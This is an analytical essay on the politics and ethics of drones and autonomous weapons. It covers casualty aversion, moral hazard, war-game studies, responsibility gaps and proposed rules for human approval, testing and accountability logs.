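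Sidman and Norpoth (2012) re-examined Mueller's two wars with more polls, including rare ones about victory, and also found that the prospect of victory mattered. It is less clear whether expecting victory leads people to support a war or the other way round. The political scientists Adam Berinsky and James Druckman have suggested that people who already support a war, perhaps because their party does, then say that it is going well.

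A government that loses only machines should keep most of its public support if Mueller is right. But if Feaver and colleagues are right, it could still lose that support by losing the war, and robots would help mainly by making victory look more likely.

### The moral-hazard argument

In insurance, a moral hazard arises when people take more risks because someone else will bear the cost. A driver with full cover may park more carelessly. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps apply the idea to drones, and Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, call it probably the most pervasive moral criticism of drone warfare. Spelled out, it runs like this:

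1. When machines replace soldiers, fewer of a country's own people die.
2. When fewer die, the press, the public and the legislature pay less attention to the fighting.
3. When they pay less attention, leaders pay a lower political price for using force.
4. When the price is lower, leaders use force more often, including when they could have negotiated.

Whether fewer people die depends on what the machine replaces. A drone that replaces an infantry patrol saves far more lives than one that replaces a bomber, because crewed aircraft are already very safe against an enemy with weak air defences. In 1999, before anyone had armed a Predator drone, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. An enemy who can't reach any soldiers may also turn to terrorism against civilians, as some critics cited by Walsh and Schulzke expect.

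There is good anecdotal evidence that human losses attract attention. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, who hid for six days before marines rescued him. The episode was a huge news story, but hardly anyone noticed when a Predator drone went down over Bosnia the same summer.

In October 2017, militants ambushed a patrol near the village of Tongo Tongo in Niger and killed four American soldiers. The United States had about 800 troops in the country, and senior senators of both parties admitted they hadn't known there were so many. Weeks of news coverage and a Pentagon inquiry followed, but the mission continued until Niger's military rulers expelled the Americans in 2024. In early 2018 the US military began arming its drones in Niger, which it had wanted to do before the ambush.

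### What leaders fear

Casualties may only partly explain the US withdrawal from Somalia, which people who think that casualties decide policy usually cite. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and within days President Bill Clinton announced that US forces would leave by the end of March 1994. Walsh and Schulzke cite the sociologist James Burk, who found that public support had dropped before the battle, and other research suggesting that politicians already doubted whether rebuilding Somalia was in the national interest.

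Many leaders nevertheless concluded that Americans would not tolerate the deaths of their soldiers. Osama bin Laden drew the same lesson from the withdrawal, and in 1996 a Chinese official told the Americans, "We've watched you in Somalia, Haiti, and Bosnia, you don't have the will." If researchers such as Feaver are right, these people overestimated how much the public minds such deaths. That strengthens the moral-hazard argument in one respect, because a leader's decision depends on the political damage he expects. A president who wrongly thinks that 20 deaths would ruin him politically will feel much freer to go to war once he can send robots.

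Libya is the clearest case in which low risk to a country's own forces made military action politically easier. US law requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. When that deadline passed in 2011, Barack Obama's administration said that the bombing of Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces were in so little danger. Congress complained but did not stop the operation. The argument covered crewed aircraft as well as drones, so it again depended on the risk to Americans.

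### Asking voters about drones

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether public support for an attack depends on the forces used. They ran the same experiment on two groups: 1,000 adults representative of the US population, and 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that al-Qaeda had set up bases in Yemen and that the United States planned to attack them. The attack would use drones in one version, crewed aircraft in another and paratroopers in a third. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether it should go ahead.

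Neither group supported drone strikes significantly more than strikes by crewed aircraft, but both supported drone strikes more than an attack by paratroopers. The table gives the odds of stronger support for paratroopers divided by the odds for drones, and the share of the public that would back the paratrooper attack if half backed the drone strike.

| Sample | Odds ratio | Support for paratroopers if 50% back drones |
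|---|---|---|
| Representative, no adjustment | 0.79 | 44% |
| Representative, adjusted for age, party and so on | 0.72 | 42% |
| Mechanical Turk, same adjustments | 0.63 | 39% |
| Mechanical Turk, more adjustments | 0.65 | 39% |

The unadjusted result is only weakly significant. Participants who read about drones had been told that no Americans would be at risk, and they expected fewer American casualties than those who read about paratroopers. Both groups expected about the same chance of success and the same harm to civilians. So the extra support probably came from the lower risk to soldiers, not from a belief that drones are more precise.

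In an earlier study, *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), Walsh and Schulzke recruited more than 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk and varied the purpose of the war. Drones raised support whether the aim was to fight terrorists, stop an atrocity, restrain an aggressive state or prop up an ally. The increase was about as large as the difference in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke doubted that it would usually tip public opinion towards war.

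The effect is modest, but six to eleven points would matter a great deal in an evenly divided country. These experiments also measure support before anyone has died. Mueller's curve describes how support falls as deaths accumulate over years of war, so the gap in support between a war fought by robots and one fought by infantry could grow much wider.

The study's most direct test of moral hazard varied whether participants read that a peaceful alternative to the attack was available. Support did not hold up better for drones than for troops when diplomacy might work, as it should have if drones tempt people into needless wars. The public seems to like drones slightly more in general, without becoming keener on unnecessary attacks. This is fairly good evidence against a moral hazard among voters, but it doesn't rule one out among their leaders, who have better information and more to gain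 from a quiet war.

Another of their experiments found that support for an attack fell as civilian casualties became more likely. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that voters who get used to precise drone strikes might demand even fewer civilian deaths, or might stop paying attention because none of their own people are at risk. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports a March 2021 survey in which people judged strikes partly by their purpose and the limits placed on them. When a country used drones to support its own forces and accepted outside constraints, participants could absolve it of blame for civilian deaths. That is reasonable if the constraints make strikes more careful, but a government could exploit this leniency if the constraints are not enforced.

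### How often leaders use force

Before 2008, the United States never launched more than four drone strikes a year in Pakistan. By the estimates in Walsh and Schulzke's book, it launched about 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. It would almost certainly not have sent ground troops across the border 122 times, so drones made many of these attacks possible.

But the number of drone strikes in Pakistan then fell, to 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, although the drones were getting no worse and no American pilots were dying. Walsh and Schulzke link the fall to tighter rules that the government adopted as criticism of civilian deaths grew there. The earlier rise had also followed a rule change, which let operators attack groups of armed men without identifying them. Drones let officials run a large campaign without risking pilots' lives, but they still decided how large it would be.

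The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, thinks the pattern is general. About 100 countries now have access to military drones, and he argues in a 2025 book that leaders use them where they would not have risked a crew. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes him calling this effect "revolutionary". But he adds that the resulting confrontations often don't escalate.

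### "We are not going to war over a Predator"

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested that second claim with war games. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams, each playing a US planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

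The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for future flights, or a show of force, and they joked about sending Katunia a bill. None of them recommended military strikes. All three teams that lost a crew did, and an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." Two of these three teams also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven games is a tiny sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. The three teams that chose strikes were the three whose aircrew had died. If three teams were going to choose strikes whatever the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly those three is 1 in 35.

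The games can't separate the effect of losing a crewed plane from the effect of four deaths. A follow-up survey of 158 US military officers did separate them, and the officers wanted a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot had been rescued. Since all the players and officers were American, and no opposing team could retaliate, neither study shows how a real exchange between two governments would go.

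In real incidents, states have mostly responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying they might kill 150 people and would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, and added that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States launched a cyberattack instead.

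The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that this incident didn't lead to a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. That is plausible, given what Trump said, but a little too confident, because he had at first approved the strikes knowing that nobody was on board. Governments also sometimes hold back after losing people. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people on board. President Richard Nixon sent a large fleet to the area but never ordered an attack.

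Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that leaders who expect no retaliation may also be quicker to shoot drones down, and he found this in a further war game. NATO countries seem to treat drones and crewed aircraft differently too. They typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their airspace, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonia's in September 2025, they intercepted the jets without shooting them down.

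So drones may cause more incidents while making each one less likely to lead to war. Suppose crewed aircraft would be involved in 10 incidents over some period, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to war. The expected number of wars is 10 × 0.10 = 1. If drones triple the number of incidents but cut the chance to 2 percent, the expected number falls to 30 × 0.02 = 0.6. If they increase incidents sixfold at the same 2 percent chance, it rises to 1.2. Nobody knows the real numbers. The calculation also leaves out the people whom drones kill in attacks that never become wars, such as those in Pakistan. These deaths surely anger the victims' country, though losing a drone may not anger the country that sent it.

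### Is it fair to kill without risk?

Some critics object to riskless killing even if it starts no extra wars. The legal philosopher Paul Kahn made the best-known argument in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), written after the bombing of Yugoslavia. Most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, and many are conscripts. Kahn argues that soldiers may kill each other because each puts the other in danger. "Without the imposition of mutual risk, warfare is not war at all," he wrote. The paradox is that every state has good reason to protect its own soldiers, but if it removes all risk to them, it loses its justification for killing enemy soldiers. It would then have to act more like a police force, which may not shoot people just because they wear a uniform.

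Simpson (2015) argues in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* that when a superpower fights a much weaker opponent that poses no threat, the usual justifications for killing the opponent's soldiers no longer apply.

But a soldier who can't hurt a drone operator may still be about to shell a town or shoot an allied infantryman. That threat can justify killing him, just as the police may shoot a gunman who is aiming at someone else. Kahn's argument is strongest when the target endangers nobody, for example a conscript asleep in the barracks of a beaten army. Killing without risk is also older than drones. According to Olsthoorn, the dominant view within the military is that using drones differs little from bombing from a high altitude. In Ukraine, both sides have drones and hunt each other's operators, so operators on both sides are at risk.

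Defenders of drones also appeal to the duty, described by Strawser, not to expose soldiers to needless danger. A supporter of the moral-hazard argument might answer that the danger is useful because it makes politicians hesitate. That would mean keeping soldiers at risk to restrain their leaders, which seems unfair to people who don't choose the wars they fight. An army can have a duty to protect its soldiers even if a president might abuse the freedom this gives him.

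It doesn't follow that robots save lives overall. Deaths in extra wars could cancel out the lives saved in battle, which premise 7 of the trade-off denies. Suppose that a typical war kills *S* of a country's own soldiers and *E* other people, and that robots save all of the soldiers. The total number of deaths stays the same if the number of such wars rises by a fraction *S*/*E*. About 4,500 American troops died in the Iraq war, and the US military estimated that some 66,000 civilians died there between 2004 and 2009. Even leaving out Iraqi fighters, that gives

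4,500 / 66,000 ≈ 7%

One extra war for every fifteen would therefore cancel the gain. Premise 7 is much weaker than it looks, because most of the people killed in wars like this one are not the soldiers whom robots would replace.

The estimate assumes that the extra wars do no good. After Mogadishu, the United States was very reluctant to send troops to Africa, and it stayed out of Rwanda in 1994 while extremists murdered at least half a million people. Walsh and Schulzke's 2015 study raises the possibility that drones could make it easier to intervene against such atrocities. Predator drones could not have stopped men with machetes in thousands of villages, but a government less afraid of casualties might have taken some action.

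### What autonomy would change

Nearly all of this evidence concerns remote-controlled drones. Making them autonomous would save few additional soldiers where the radio link works, so it should add little to the moral hazard by reducing casualties. Autonomy could still make force easier to use, because a country can only fly as many remote-controlled drones at once as its trained operators can handle. With autonomous drones, a small staff could run a large campaign, and fewer people would be in a position to object or tell a journalist.

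The political consequences of killing civilians might also change, since people seem to blame the operator less and the commander more when a machine picks the target. A government could also claim that an attack was a malfunction, which might calm a crisis if true, but it could make the same claim falsely to avoid blame.

Experiments have not yet settled whether autonomy makes people more willing to fight. In a study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, Americans chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone after an imaginary commander had already decided to attack, so that choice did not test whether autonomy affects support for attacking. Lin-Greenberg also leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

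In his war games, the teams that lost a Predator held back because people talked it over for half an hour and decided that a machine wasn't worth a war. An autonomous weapon with permission to return fire might respond before anyone had that conversation. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, ran a war game in which the United States and its Asian allies faced China and North Korea, with such weapons on several sides. They reported in 2020 that the machines' speed had led to escalation the players did not intend.

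## If fewer people die, does it matter that nobody answers?

Suppose that autonomous weapons start no extra wars and wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers would in the same fighting, say, 30 a year instead of 50. Suppose also that everyone behind the machines took proper care, so it would be unfair to blame anybody for the 30 deaths. According to premise 8 of the trade-off, saving the 20 lives matters more than having someone to answer for the other 30. Whether that is right depends on what accountability is for.

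### What accountability is for

| Purpose | Does it need an individual culprit? | What else could serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring crime and carelessness | Partly | Payments for each death, loss of command |
| Learning from the error | No | An inquiry and a redesign |
| Punishing the guilty | Yes | Nothing |
| Recognising the victims | Partly | An explanation, an apology, compensation |
| Public control of force | No | A parliament that can question officials and ground the weapon |

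Human Rights Watch puts deterrence first among the reasons for accountability. It cites the legal scholar Dinah Shelton, who writes that people commit fewer offences as consequences become more certain. But in the example nobody has committed an offence. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, therefore asks why responsibility gaps should be a problem. If a gap opens only when nobody was careless or malicious, people can still be blamed for carelessness, so they still have a reason to take care.

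Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the gap is bad enough to outweigh 20 lives. He also objects to the philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas's comparison of a blameless user of AI to a soldier who takes every reasonable precaution when shooting an arrow but still kills the wrong person. Champagne thinks a better comparison is the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who may choose their own direction. He argues that the maker of a truly autonomous robot can always say that the robot's choice had nothing to do with the maker.

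Königs seems right about present weapons, which don't choose anything in that sense and which their makers can test. But his argument works only if outsiders can tell careful makers from careless ones. If a company that skipped its tests can give the same excuse as one that ran them, both escape blame, and skipping them saves money. So deterrence depends heavily on investigators being able to see the test records, even when they blame nobody.

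A military can also impose consequences without a trial. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another through negligence. The Navy relieves her of command anyway, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Losing a command is a heavy penalty, but it is much easier to justify than prison for someone who did not make the mistake herself.

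To learn from a death, an army needs an explanation more than a culprit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on the work of Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who argues that officials reflect on their failures and do better when they have to explain them in public. Fear of punishment can get in the way, because people who expect to be prosecuted have a reason to hide evidence. For this reason, under international rules, the purpose of an air-crash investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. An army could investigate deaths caused by a machine in the same way. A software fix can reach every copy of the machine, whereas some of what a crew learns is lost when its members leave, but nobody will write the fix unless someone investigates the death.

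Punishment is the only purpose of accountability that cannot be served in another way. But if nobody is guilty, nobody deserves punishment, so its absence is not an injustice, although the relatives of those killed may still feel that it is.

Recognition is harder to classify. Human Rights Watch quotes the idea that a crime "conveys a message" that the victim's rights count for little, and that punishment corrects this message. A blameless error conveys no such message, though an army that dismisses the error does. An explanation, an apology and compensation could help, but *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) notes that such gaps can make these harder to seek as well. Human Rights Watch also argues that when a court identifies the guilty person, the victims' community has less reason to blame a whole nation, and such blame can lead to revenge. With a machine there is no such person to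 identify, so this loss seems real, though there is no measure of its size.

The public can control the use of force even when nobody is guilty. If a weapon kills too many people, a parliament can stop paying for it or a minister can resign. Parliament needs information, but a government can withhold it whether or not a person chose the target, as the Pentagon's delay in publishing its findings on the school at Minab shows.

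### The bridge and the malaria drug

People could therefore still get most of what they want from accountability without a culprit, if governments supplied the substitutes. Whether an army may use a weapon it knows will kill some people wrongly is a separate question. Simpson and Müller (2015) argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that it may, as long as such failures are rare enough.

Simpson and Müller start with the example of a bridge. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years, nobody may be to blame, because building it to withstand that much water would have used money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and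 Müller call the reliability that a product ought to have its "tolerance level".

A medicine is a closer comparison, because one failure is little evidence of whether the product is good enough. Suppose the standard for the malaria drug mefloquine allows hallucinations in at most 1 in 1,000 patients. When one patient hallucinates, his doctor can't tell from that case whether the drug meets the standard. Someone has to count the cases across all patients. The drug's maker knew some patients would suffer, so it is responsible and may owe them compensation, but it has done nothing blameworthy if the drug is valuable overall.

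Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to a weapon that attacks, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. They argue that if this is the best standard anyone can reasonably demand, the deaths are tragic and go against the victims' rights, but nobody has acted wrongly. People are to blame, however, if the government fails to regulate the weapon, engineers fail to build it to the standard, or officers use it outside its limits.

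### People who never accepted the risk

The family whose truck the loitering munition hit made no such choice as a driver makes in crossing a bridge, which the driver also benefits from. Simpson and Müller raise this objection themselves, using a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads own cars. The Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk, so they get none of the benefit and may be run over.

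Their answer concerns how much risk each person bears. They imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so on average 40 of them will die. A government can choose among several policies, two of them from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
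| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of the rest. Policy G also spreads risk unequally, but it raises nobody's risk. Policy H would be fairer than G, but it can't be achieved by sending machines, because that removes all of the soldiers' risk and leaves some for civilians. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like G. They set two conditions: civilians in the enemy country must face less risk than they would from an all-human army, and that risk must be as low as technology allows.

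In the example, the fall from 50 deaths to 30 may not meet the first condition for everybody. Suppose crews killed 45 people in towns and 5 on farms, and machines kill 15 in each place because they confuse farm pickups with military ones. The total is 30, but the farmers' risk has tripled, which makes the weapon like policy F. This could easily happen, because every copy of a machine makes the same kind of mistake about the same kind of people. Simpson and Müller require that a risk be justifiable to each person who bears it, so an army that relies on their argument would have to show who dies as well as how many.

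Simpson and Müller compare the civilians to villagers who live below a new dam. The dam might burst, but without it more villagers would drown in ordinary floods, so they are better off. However, nobody causes the floods, while the army that offers to kill 30 people a year is the one that was killing 50. If it is fighting a just war as carefully as it can, the comparison is reasonable. If it is the aggressor, it is more like a robber who wants credit for shooting fewer bystanders. The argument compares ways of fighting and does not excuse the war. Simpson and Müller accept this, and they treat the worry that such weapons make war too likely as a serious objection they have not answered.

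Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticize the idea of a tolerance level. They say it comes close to begging the question, because people disagree about whether AI can have reasonable standards like those for bridges. They also fear that engineers would end up deciding what is "technologically feasible". They point out that courts have moved away from letting doctors alone define medical negligence, because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative.

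Simpson and Müller want public authorities to test and license the weapons, which meets part of this objection. But an authority that licenses a weapon answers to the country that will fire it, where the farmers have no vote, whereas the authority that licenses a malaria drug answers to the people who will take it. Simpson and Müller's argument shows that a blameless death can be permissible, but it gives the farmers little reason to trust whoever decides how many such deaths are acceptable.

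### The price of a clear conscience

Refusing to use a more precise machine also causes deaths. Filler attributes any accountability gap to choices by institutions, but he also warns against choosing human decision-makers just to keep responsibility clear. A commander who uses a less discriminating human process when a more precise AI system is available accepts "foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety". In the example, that harm is 20 extra deaths in the first year.

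The difficulty is that Filler describes the AI system as more precise but "less proven". The commander then has no assurance that the toll will be 30. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the tests were misleading and that the real figure is 100. The expected number of deaths is

0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 = 51,

which is slightly worse than the human crews. Filler also writes that a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands. His two points are compatible if the duty to use the machine grows with the evidence that it works.

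In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher, who welcomes some responsibility gaps, describes how people cope with choices that wrong somebody whatever they decide. They may persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, accept the burden, or pass it to somebody else. Passing it on can move the distress to that person, as when Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic images so that other users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so giving it the choice removes some of the burden instead of moving it.

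Danaher's examples come mostly from hospitals and public spending, but officers face tragic choices too. Suppose an officer can destroy a rocket launcher beside a block of flats. If she fires, she will probably kill some residents, and if she doesn't, the rockets will kill people in a town across the border. She might reasonably prefer not to have to choose.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci would say that someone who hands a decision to a machine is still responsible for the result. In a case like one of his, hospital managers let a machine allocate their budget. They would have been responsible for the result if they had decided it themselves, and he sees no reason why using a machine should change that. Danaher replies that handing over a decision can be blameless even when the outcome is tragic. If two farmers let an arbitrator divide a disputed field and the division turns out badly for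 one of them, neither has done anything wrong. He concedes that people will sometimes pretend a choice was tragic to dodge blame, so he wants open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice. He also suggests social insurance funds to compensate people if delegating it causes unexpected harm.

Even if Danaher is right, his argument covers few of the 30 deaths. The strike on a family's truck, which the munition misidentified as military, was an error rather than a dilemma, because sparing the family would have wronged nobody. Danaher also thinks it can be better if a machine does not reveal how it weighed the options. That might comfort the officer, but it would deny the residents' relatives an explanation, which is one of the easiest things for an army to give them.

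Filler values the burden that Danaher wants to lift. He thinks guilt and hesitation show that a commander takes responsibility seriously, and that they restrain violence. That is plausible, but the studies of soldiers' distress after killing don't show that expecting this distress made soldiers more careful. If it doesn't make them more careful, keeping the burden on people adds to the suffering without saving lives.

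### Must someone answer if a war is to be just?

Sparrow would reject the comparison of 50 with 30. He holds that an army may fight only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes, so a lower death toll can't make up for breaking this condition. Part of his case comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1972 that whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject". Even an enemy should be able to recognise that someone is treating him as a person. Sparrow thinks this relationship is missing if nobody is responsible for the killing.

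Simpson and Müller reply that disrespect depends partly on convention. Hardly anyone still thinks killing soldiers with artillery is an insult, and shoppers soon got used to self-checkout machines. They expect people to get used to armed robots too. This is one of their weaker arguments, because people can get used to something that wrongs them, and an artillery officer is accountable for where she aims.

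The difference in deaths is a greater problem for Sparrow. If machines killed one person a year and crews still killed 50, his condition that someone be responsible for every death would favour the crews, and another 49 people would die each year. Most people at risk would presumably prefer the machines. Simpson and Müller allow that some might not, as some shoppers will pay a higher price to avoid a tax. Nobody seems to have asked people who live near a front line which they would prefer.

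It also matters whether someone must actually be held to account or whether it is enough that someone could be. If armies must hold people to account, the US air war against Islamic State seems to fail this condition even without robots, judging by the records that Azmat Khan obtained. If the possibility is enough, the condition does little for the families, who may never hear from anyone. Sparrow can rightly reply that armies ought to do better at holding their human crews to account, but until they do, it is hard to see why 20 people a year should die to preserve a kind of accountability that exists mainly in principle.

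### The same example over twenty years

Accountability might also save lives, if it makes human crews more careful every year. If it cuts their wrongful killings by 10 percent a year while the machine never improves, the crews wrongfully kill 50 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ people in year *n*. After *n* years, their total is 500 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), and the machine's is 30*n*.

| Year | Killed by crews that year | Killed by machines that year | Crews' total so far | Machines' total so far |
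|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 30 | 205 | 150 |
| 6 | 29.5 | 30 | 234 | 180 |
| 11 | 17.4 | 30 | 343 | 330 |
| 12 | 15.7 | 30 | 359 | 360 |
| 20 | 6.8 | 30 | 439 | 600 |

After five years, the machine has killed about 55 fewer people than the crews. From the sixth year the crews kill fewer people annually, and from the twelfth their total is also lower. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could therefore reject premise 8.

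But a decline of 10 percent a year is a generous assumption, because people rarely answer for mistaken strikes. If the decline were 2 percent, the crews' yearly toll would drop below the machine's only in year 27, and their cumulative toll would do so only in year 57.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the machine never gets better. With the crews back at 10 percent, a fairly modest improvement in the machine changes the result:

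| Machine's improvement per year | Crews' yearly toll is lower from | Crews' total is lower from |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 6 | Year 12 |
| 5% | Year 11 | Year 32 |
| 6% | Year 13 | Never |
| 10% | Never | Never |

So the machine's advantage can last if its makers keep correcting its errors. They will do that only if someone investigates the deaths, gives them honest data and makes them spend money on the problem. If an army declined to investigate because there was no culprit, the errors would go uncorrected, as in the top row.

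All these figures assume that the number of strikes stays the same. If strikes without crews are cheaper and politically easier, armies may carry out more of them. Two-thirds more strikes would raise the machine's first-year toll from 30 to 50 and cancel its whole initial advantage. Growth can also cancel the improvements. If each strike becomes 10 percent safer every year but the number of strikes rises by 11 percent, then

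0.90 × 1.11 ≈ 1.00,

and the machine goes on killing about 30 people a year, as if it had never improved. A government could truthfully announce a record low error rate every year while this was happening. Simpson and Müller's first condition concerns the risk that civilians face from all of an army's operations, so a low error rate per strike is not enough to meet it.

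## What rules could keep both the benefit and the accountability?

Governments, lawyers and campaigners have proposed at least five rules that might keep both the lives that machines save and the accountability. If any of them did, premise 6 of the trade-off, that no available rule or design would keep both, would be false. Each rule addresses some of the four losses that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish: someone to blame, an explanation for the people affected, an explanation to the public, and care taken in advance.

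| Rule | What it mainly restores | What it gives up | How it could become a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Blame, care | Attacks without a radio link or with only seconds to act | People approve whatever the software proposes |
| Limits on targets, area and time | Care, and blame for whoever sets them too wide | Attacks on infantry and borrowed vehicles | The area covers half the front |
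| Testing and certification | Care | Months of use | Easy tests that nobody repeats |
| A named officer and preserved logs | Both explanations, some blame | Very little | The officer takes the blame for others, or the army hides the logs |
| Notifying the legislature | Explanation to the public | Some secrecy | A vague summary that nobody checks |

### A person behind every attack

If a person chooses the target, a court has someone to try. Command responsibility can also apply, because a general can be held responsible for failing to prevent a human subordinate's crime. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, want weapons to require human input at specific steps of targeting, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

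ARI proposes that Congress guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the rule, and defences against fast threats such as missiles would be exempt.

Five seconds is very little. On the first day of the Iran war, the Maven system reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets. A single reviewer who spent five seconds on each would finish in

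1,000 × 5 = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

Nobody could have compared old and new satellite images of the school at Minab in that time. ARI intends the window for weapons that are about to fire, not for target lists, and it is better than nothing. But a log can show that an officer waited five seconds without showing that she thought about the target. It might be better to check reviewers by slipping known errors into the list and counting how many they catch, as airports do by adding fake images of weapons to luggage scans.

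The number of soldiers' lives lost by requiring human approval depends on jamming. It was tiny in the invented example of 100 missions, where most of the work was driving. An army that mostly fights infantry assaults would lose many more soldiers under this requirement. Its commanders would also want to use ARI's waiver often, and where jamming is constant, the waiver could become normal practice.

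### Limits on what, where and how long

Limits on a weapon still work when it loses radio contact. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group on these weapons, proposed that states restrict the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. The weapon also could not significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, for instance by learning during the mission. That would prevent much of the problem Matthias described, since the rover and lift in his examples keep learning while people use them. But a weapon that met a new kind of decoy could not adapt until someone updated it.

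A rough calculation shows how much the limits matter. Suppose a munition has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking any given civilian vehicle for a military one. If 10 civilian vehicles pass while it is searching, the chance of a wrong strike is about 0.1 percent. If the army gives it ten times as much road and ten times as long, about 1,000 vehicles pass and the chance becomes

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

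(This ignores the chance that it finds the right truck first.) The classifier is equally good in both cases. An officer who knew these figures and chose the larger area would be much easier to blame.

The draft sets no maximum area or duration, so an army could technically comply by drawing its "defined perimeter" around a whole province. An army would find it harder to evade a rule that made the officer estimate how many civilian vehicles the weapon would encounter.

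In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) proposes stricter limits that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and allow the rest to attack only things that are military by nature. A tank meets that test, but a petrol station becomes a lawful target only through its use, purpose or location. If Ukrainian investigators are right that Russia let a drone's AI choose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, this rule would have forbidden the attack even if soldiers were buying fuel there.

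The ban on targeting people would also avoid the problem of machines not recognising surrender. But it gives up more of the benefit than the other limits, because clearing infantry out of trenches is one of the most dangerous jobs a soldier has. Remote-controlled robots could still do that job where the control link works.

### Testing before use

Under the *Rolling text*, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, review whether their use would be lawful, and repeat the review after any change that significantly affects targeting. ARI would require suppliers to prove qualities such as robustness and explainability before winning a contract, and to list known failures and suitable uses on a standard form.

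Testing for rare errors takes many trials. To be 95 percent confident that a munition picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 launches, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.05. If one error occurs, they need about 4,700. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but the simulated roads have to resemble the real ones. ARI notes that a model trained on aerial images of Houston would do badly in Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. Testers have to start again after a major software update, and armies in Ukraine can't always wait for them to finish.

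Waiting can still save lives. In the earlier example, using a less proven machine at once meant 51 expected deaths in the first year, against 50 with human crews. Suppose instead that the army keeps its crews for six months while a reliable test finds out whether the machine would kill 30 people a year (a 70 percent chance) or 100, and then uses whichever is safer, machine or crews. The expected deaths in the first year are

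25 + (0.7 × 15) + (0.3 × 25) = 43.

So testing beats both using the machine immediately and never using it, though the calculation leaves out soldiers who die during the wait.

Certification mostly restores the care people take before a weapon is used. It also helps outsiders tell an honest manufacturer from a careless one. But everyone could use the certificate as an excuse. The officer could say the weapon was certified, and the testers could reply that she used it in conditions they never tested. Listing the tested conditions on the certificate would settle much of that argument, because the officer would have to answer for using the weapon outside them.

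### A name and a log

A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it hits something, and jamming may stop it from transmitting data first. The most useful record is therefore one the army makes before launch. It should contain the officer's name, the software version, the target profile, the area, the time limit and the error rate she had seen. It should also name whoever approved the profile and the tests. A record that names only the officer would help shift blame onto her for failures she had little control over, which Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

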